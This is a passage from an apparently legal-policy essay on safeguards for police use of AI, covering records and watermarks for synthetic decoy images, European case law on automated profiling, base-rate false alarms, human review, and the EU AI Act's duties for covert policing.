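The supervisor should keep the file of each decoy picture, the instructions that produced it, any source photographs, and the places and dates of every post. Destroying records protects people when the state holds their private conversations, but a decoy picture is the state's own product. Other people may still have copies after the police have deleted theirs, and nobody could then prove that the picture was fake. According to The Federalist, the Justice Department's inspector general recommended something similar for FBI employees' photographs, including a record of where and when agents post them.

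Investigators can ask for consent beforehand because the person depicted is usually not the suspect. Law&Crime reports that American rules already require written consent to use somebody's online identity, except in extreme urgency. The inspector general also wanted the FBI to explain the risks to its employees and get approval from senior managers, and the FBI accepted his recommendations. Approval from outside the investigation matters even when officers alter their own faces, because a junior detective may find it hard to refuse her sergeant.

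Nobody can ask for consent from a person who happens to resemble an invented face. The police can reduce the risk of such a resemblance by running the portrait through an image search before using it and discarding it if a real person looks too similar.

### Hidden marks and withdrawal

The exemption allows image generators that leave no mark, but the police need only pictures that the suspect can't identify as synthetic. A provider could build in a hidden watermark, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that software can find only with a secret key, and give the key to the supervisor. A police force that found the Hartford pictures on another site could then ask the supervisor whether the girl was real and get an answer within minutes, without learning anything about the operation.

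The European Commission wants ordinary marks to carry no information about who created the content. Marks on undisclosed government content should follow the same rule and contain only a random number that leads to the sealed record.

Photographing the screen or heavily editing a picture may destroy its hidden mark, so the supervisor should also store a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the picture and that stays nearly the same after resizing or compression. Each operation should have its own key, because if a key leaked, criminals could unmask every decoy that used it.

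When the operation ends, the police should remove the profile or advertisement and ask the platform to delete its copies. An advertisement still online a year after the arrests arguably no longer serves to investigate crime, so the exemption would no longer cover it and it would need a label. The police can't recall copies that other people have saved, but they can release the fingerprints so that platforms recognise the picture as synthetic. For the images that German officers upload to closed groups, the supervisor could add the fingerprints to the lists platforms already use to block known abuse material, with a note for investigators that the images show no real child. That has to wait until the operation is over, because a blocked upload would expose the officer.

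A suspect who demands a selfie expects it within minutes, so the judge can approve Caleb's face once, together with the kinds of picture that may show it, such as ordinary clothed portraits. Each time the software makes a new picture, it can add the hidden mark and send a copy to the sealed record. The order would not cover naked pictures, so the officer would have to refuse a request for one, as a real 15-year-old should be able to.

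## What safeguards does covert automated profiling need?

The police collected thirty people's messages, and a second program picked out the boy who had boasted about pills in the football chat. Nobody had chosen him as a target. Lawyers can rely on judgments about automated systems in cases about profiling, whereas for covert chatbots they mostly have to argue from cases about telephone taps and undercover officers.

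### May the police analyse everyone's data?

Since 2015, French law has let the intelligence services run software on the networks of phone and internet companies to look for connections that suggest a terrorist threat. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, challenged this. In 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a state may order automated analysis of all customers' traffic and location data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for as long as strictly necessary. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where. An ordinary drug investigation would not meet the conditions. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the order.

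The rules on air passengers are looser. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send a national unit the booking details of everyone flying between the EU and other countries. Before the passengers arrive, software compares these details with lists of wanted people and with preset criteria. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the Court of Justice of the EU accepted it for terrorism and serious crime, while describing it as continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance. A state may include every flight within the EU only while it faces a terrorist threat. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have reasons for the selection.

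Automated profiling may need safeguards even when police analyse only data they already hold. Hesse's police bought the Gotham platform from the American company Palantir in 2017 and renamed it hessenDATA. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes how the platform links case files, police telexes, phone records and material from seized phones. At the hearing, the state's interior ministry said hessenDATA had 2,099 users and was used in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of those cases, the police were trying to prevent future crimes rather than avert a specific danger.

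The German Federal Constitutional Court held that automated police data analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software uses, in addition to the interference caused by collecting the data. The court's summary of the ruling, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), explains that the software can add assumptions about a person's contacts to what the police already have, and so come close to a full profile. It can also make suspects of innocent people whose data the police collected for some other reason, such as a witness to a burglary. The court therefore made the conditions for using the software depend on what the law lets it do.

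| What the law allows | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Any data and any method, including self-learning software and open searches | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty |
| Limited data and methods, so that the intrusion is much smaller | An identifiable danger to a less weighty interest, or a lower threshold if the interest is particularly weighty |
| Only what officers could find by hand, more slowly, or only dangerous places | Respect for the purpose for which they collected the data |

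An identifiable danger means, roughly, that facts already point to a certain kind of event and to people who may be involved. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed almost any data and method without requiring such a danger, so the court held both unconstitutional. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to keep out self-learning software, but the court found this too unclear. The court judges a law by what it permits, so it rejected the governments' argument that software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. For the same reason, a legislature can't defend a vague profiling law by pointing out that the police currently use a simple program.

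The judges let Hesse keep using its law until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions. One condition barred the police from entering information from undercover investigators, informants or telephone taps into the platform. It was temporary and did not bind the legislature afterwards, but it suggests that scoring messages a chatbot has collected covertly needs much stronger grounds than searching old case files.

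### One hundred million journeys

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a system wrongly flags one innocent traveller in 1,000, so its supplier can truthfully advertise that it clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people. If an authority runs it on 100 million journeys, of which 100 involve a real target, and it catches all 100, it will also flag about 100,000 innocent travellers.

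| Stage | Journeys by real targets | Journeys by innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| All journeys | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 100 | About 100,000 |
| Passed on by reviewers who clear 99 per cent of the innocent | 100 | About 1,000 |

Only about one hit in 1,000 is correct. A border officer who thinks that a flagged traveller is 99.9 per cent likely to be a target is committing the base-rate fallacy. For half of the hits to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than one innocent traveller in a million. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) makes the same point about fingerprints. A matching system that fails in 0.1 per cent of cases produces about 1,000 false matches in a database of a million people, and about 295,000 in a database of 295 million, the number expected in the EU's border system.

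Real systems can produce a smaller share of false hits than the invented one. In 2018 and 2019, human checks showed that at least five out of six people flagged from airline bookings were false hits, according to European Commission figures cited by the Court of Justice of the EU. The figure includes matches with lists of wanted people, so it doesn't show how well the criteria work on their own. The judges did not think the errors made the system unsuitable, because it had identified some dangerous passengers. But they held that its suitability essentially depends on people checking the hits properly.

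Reviewing the 100,100 hits in the example at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for ten officers. Even if the reviewers wrongly pass on only one in 100 of the innocent travellers flagged, they will still refer ten innocent people to the police for every target.

Without a record of what happened to each hit, the authority would have only the supplier's claim about the error rate and couldn't find out which criterion caused most of the mistakes. Some people also get more false alarms than others. A student who books late, pays in cash and travels without a suitcase may set off the same criterion on every trip. If her file shows only that the software has flagged her four times, the fifth officer may assume there is a good reason for it. The record should therefore show that officers cleared her each time, and why.

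Records of hits don't show whom the software missed. An authority can estimate how often it misses people by adding invented bookings that should trigger an alert, as airport security staff do with dummy weapons.

### What a human reviewer has to do

EU judges require substantive human review of automated hits. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person must re-examine each hit before the authorities take any measure against someone. In the passenger case, it held that the unit may pass on a hit only if the review finds reasonable suspicion and the result does not appear discriminatory. Reviewers need clear, objective criteria that they all apply consistently, and they must document their work. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's result takes priority.

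Article 11 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law allows such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. It always prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

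The word "solely" is a weak point because if an officer visits the boy on account of his high score, the decision is formally the officer's. Adensamer and Klausner argue that reviewers must understand the output well enough to exert real control over it. Otherwise they expect a "responsibility vacuum", in which the managers, the programmers and the officer each have a reason to think someone else should answer for a mistake. They also cite a study in which staff on a child welfare hotline noticed errors and responded sensibly, so human review can work when reviewers are trained for it.

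Bias matters more in automated profiling than it did when officers made such judgements by themselves. Adensamer and Klausner calculate that a biased caseworker with twelve cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year, whereas biased software used by 300 caseworkers could affect 900,000, and nobody could avoid it by asking for a different caseworker.

A simple test of the review is to show officers the score only after they have read the messages and written down whether they see grounds for suspicion. The supervisor can also check how often they reject hits. In the example with 100 million journeys, almost all hits are wrong, so a reviewer who confirms half of them can't be checking properly.

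### Criteria that software cannot change by itself

The passenger directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. The Court of Justice of the EU concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the human reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger can't show in court that the result was discriminatory.

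The criteria must target people who could reasonably be suspected, and they must include circumstances that count in a person's favour. They may not rely on characteristics such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health, and neutrally worded criteria are also prohibited if they put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A rule that adds points for ordering a special meal would do this, because many passengers order one for religious or medical reasons. The unit must also review the criteria regularly to reduce false alarms.

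It is unclear how this applies to a large language model that reads a chat and gives each member a score. The supplier can freeze the model so that it no longer learns, and a government could then argue that its criteria are fixed, even though nobody could write them down. The stricter reading seems better, because the Court's worry about opaque software applies equally to a frozen model. A government would reply that the ruling interprets one word in a directive on airline bookings. Germany's judges did not ban self-learning software for the police, but they treated it as a reason for stricter conditions.

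To avoid this problem, the police could use the model to find messages that meet a written criterion, such as "offers pills for sale", and require it to quote each one. An officer can check a quotation in seconds. In the boy's case, the officer would read the joke in context instead of seeing only a score of 78 out of 100.

### How much of the system can stay secret?

Authorities often want to keep their profiling criteria secret so that criminals can't adapt. The Dutch government made this argument for SyRI, a system that combined data on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to find people likely to commit welfare or tax fraud. No one had to tell people that the software had produced a risk report on them.

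In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled, in a case brought by civil rights organisations, that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, so the court could not verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The risk of discrimination was serious because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

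Secrecy also makes it hard to prove that the police used a system. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him on the underground a few days later. He suspected that they had used facial recognition to identify and find him, but Russian law did not require the police to record this or tell him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how the police had identified him so quickly. It found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester for a minor offence did not meet a pressing social need.

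Under the passenger ruling, the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria to a passenger during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs operate. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

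Profiling laws could require the police to publish which data they use, what kind of behaviour the system flags and how many hits were wrong, and to disclose the exact thresholds only to the judge. The public could then see how well the system works, while a smuggler would learn little. Germany's judges already require part of this. A legislature that leaves the detailed rules to the police must make sure they document and publish the criteria they apply.

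### What the AI Act and the police data directive add

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A score that predicts offending by all thirty members of the football chat probably falls under the ban, since the police had such facts about only one of them. The force would argue that it scored what people wrote, not their personalities. That could be a decent argument for the boy's boast, but hardly for the girl's messages about her parents' divorce.

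Most other police profiling is high-risk under the Act, which means that it is legal but subject to special duties.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Limits in covert police work |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, Article 26(11) | Deployers tell people that a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them | The police follow the data directive instead, which lets them delay, restrict or omit information to protect an investigation |
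| Registration, Article 49 | Providers and public authorities enter systems in an EU database | Police entries are shorter and in a non-public section, which only the Commission and certain supervisors can see |
| Logs, Articles 12 and 26 | Systems record events automatically, and deployers keep the logs for at least six months | The logs may be gone before the person learns anything |
| Impact assessment, Article 27 | Before first use, public bodies assess who could suffer harm, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong | The results go to the supervisor, with no duty to publish them |
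| Explanation, Article 86 | People can ask what role the system played in a decision that significantly affects them | It requires a decision, and other laws may restrict it |

The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation refers to the same category of systems, so it will probably be of little use before then. For now, people depend on the ban, data protection law and human rights law.

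Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act already requires deployers to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, subject to the police exemption. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so it covers a program that infers from a child's voice message that he plans to buy drugs. According to the European Commission, the notice only has to tell people that the system is in operation, not why. The Act classifies all emotion recognition that it doesn't prohibit as high-risk, so from December 2027 a police force that is allowed to keep its use secret will still need an impact assessment and logs.

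Under the EU's police data directive, people who ask for their data can also learn where it came from and who has received it, unless secrecy is still necessary. The directive doesn't expressly entitle them to learn the logic behind a score, as the General Data Protection Regulation does for certain automated decisions. It does require police to distinguish, as far as possible, between facts and personal assessments. Police would break that rule if they wrote "sells pills" in someone's file because a program gave that person a high score. They should record that a program inferred this, from which message and on what date.

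### Police systems in Germany, France and the United States

Germany's 2023 ruling changed the conditions for police analysis platforms but did not stop them from spreading. Hesse rewrote its law that year. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have also used Palantir software, and the parliament of Baden-Württemberg passed a law authorising such a platform in November 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, has brought constitutional complaints against several of these laws, including Bavaria's in 2025.

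France has kept the algorithms that led to the *La Quadrature du Net* case. It strengthened oversight in 2021. If the prime minister wants to approve surveillance against the advice of the independent oversight commission, the highest administrative court now normally has to decide before the surveillance begins. In 2024 parliament extended the algorithms' use to foreign interference, as a trial until 2028.

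The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's rules, so much depends on cities and states. Chicago's police gave scores to hundreds of thousands of people to predict who would be involved in a shooting. A 2016 RAND Corporation study of an early version found that people on its list were no less likely to become victims than similar people, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Chicago abandoned the scores in 2019. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, as Adensamer and Klausner report. They also describe the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged a court's use of software that predicts reoffending. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted such software in principle but warned of its limitations.

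### When nobody was chosen as a target

A judge who authorises a telephone tap asks why the police suspect a particular person. When software looks for suspects among everyone, there is no such person yet, so the judge has to approve the system instead. As with bulk interception, the authority should get independent approval before it runs the system. The order should list the offence, the data, the criteria and their weights, the software version and an end date, and the judge should approve any change.

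The judge also needs to know how many people the criteria will flag. The force can run the system on old data and report how many hits were correct. The order can then set a maximum number of hits, based on how many the reviewers can examine properly. If the software exceeds that limit, the force has to stop and explain.

This procedure would probably have spared the boy in the football chat. The police were looking for an adult who approaches children, so suitable criteria would include asking a child for photographs or trying to move the child to another app. Mentioning pills has nothing to do with that offence, so a judge reviewing the criteria would ask why it was included.

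Some people would refuse to authorise individual scores at all. At a British workshop, Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to assess 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that rated risk assessment and predictive profiling called it unacceptable, while all three that rated crime hotspot mapping software considered it a medium risk. The participants objected to predicting reoffending at all, not just to how the police do it. The organisers recruited mostly through networks concerned with racial bias, so the result doesn't represent British opinion. But half of the participants were police, so it is hard to dismiss as hostility to the force. Their objection is stronger when a score stands in for evidence than when it only tells an officer which message to read first.

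Notifying everyone individually would make little sense when the software has processed 100 million journeys. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's judges sensibly required the authority to publish general information about the analysis for everyone. The authority must also individually notify anyone whose data match the criteria and whom it identifies to look more closely, as soon as this no longer endangers its work. In the travel example, the 99,000 innocent people whom reviewers cleared from the booking data alone could rely on the published information. The 1,000 whom the police investigated further would each get a letter, and so would the real targets once it was safe.

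The notice must give the person enough information to dispute the inference. The directive already gives the boy a right to correction if the data are wrong, for instance because someone else used his account. But he did write that he could get pills, so the data are right and only the conclusion is wrong. He needs to know which message counted so that he can explain that it was a joke, and an officer who hasn't seen the score should then decide afresh. The supervisor can also rerun the program without that message to see how far the score falls, a test that is impossible with a detective's hunch. If the joke accounts for nearly all of the score, the score adds little evidence beyond the joke.

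People can challenge an automated inference only if the police keep it long enough. Adensamer and Klausner found that the EU's border rules contain no provision for storing the result of a fingerprint comparison. That protects privacy, but it leaves a wrongly matched traveller with no record to correct. A sealed record that only the supervisor and the person affected can use would solve this. If the challenge succeeds, the case also has to count as an error in the system's statistics.

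A teenager who sees only his own score can't tell whether the program's scores tend to be wrong for teenagers from his part of town. The supervisory body should therefore publish error rates for different groups, and organisations should be able to challenge the system as a whole, as they did with SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system.
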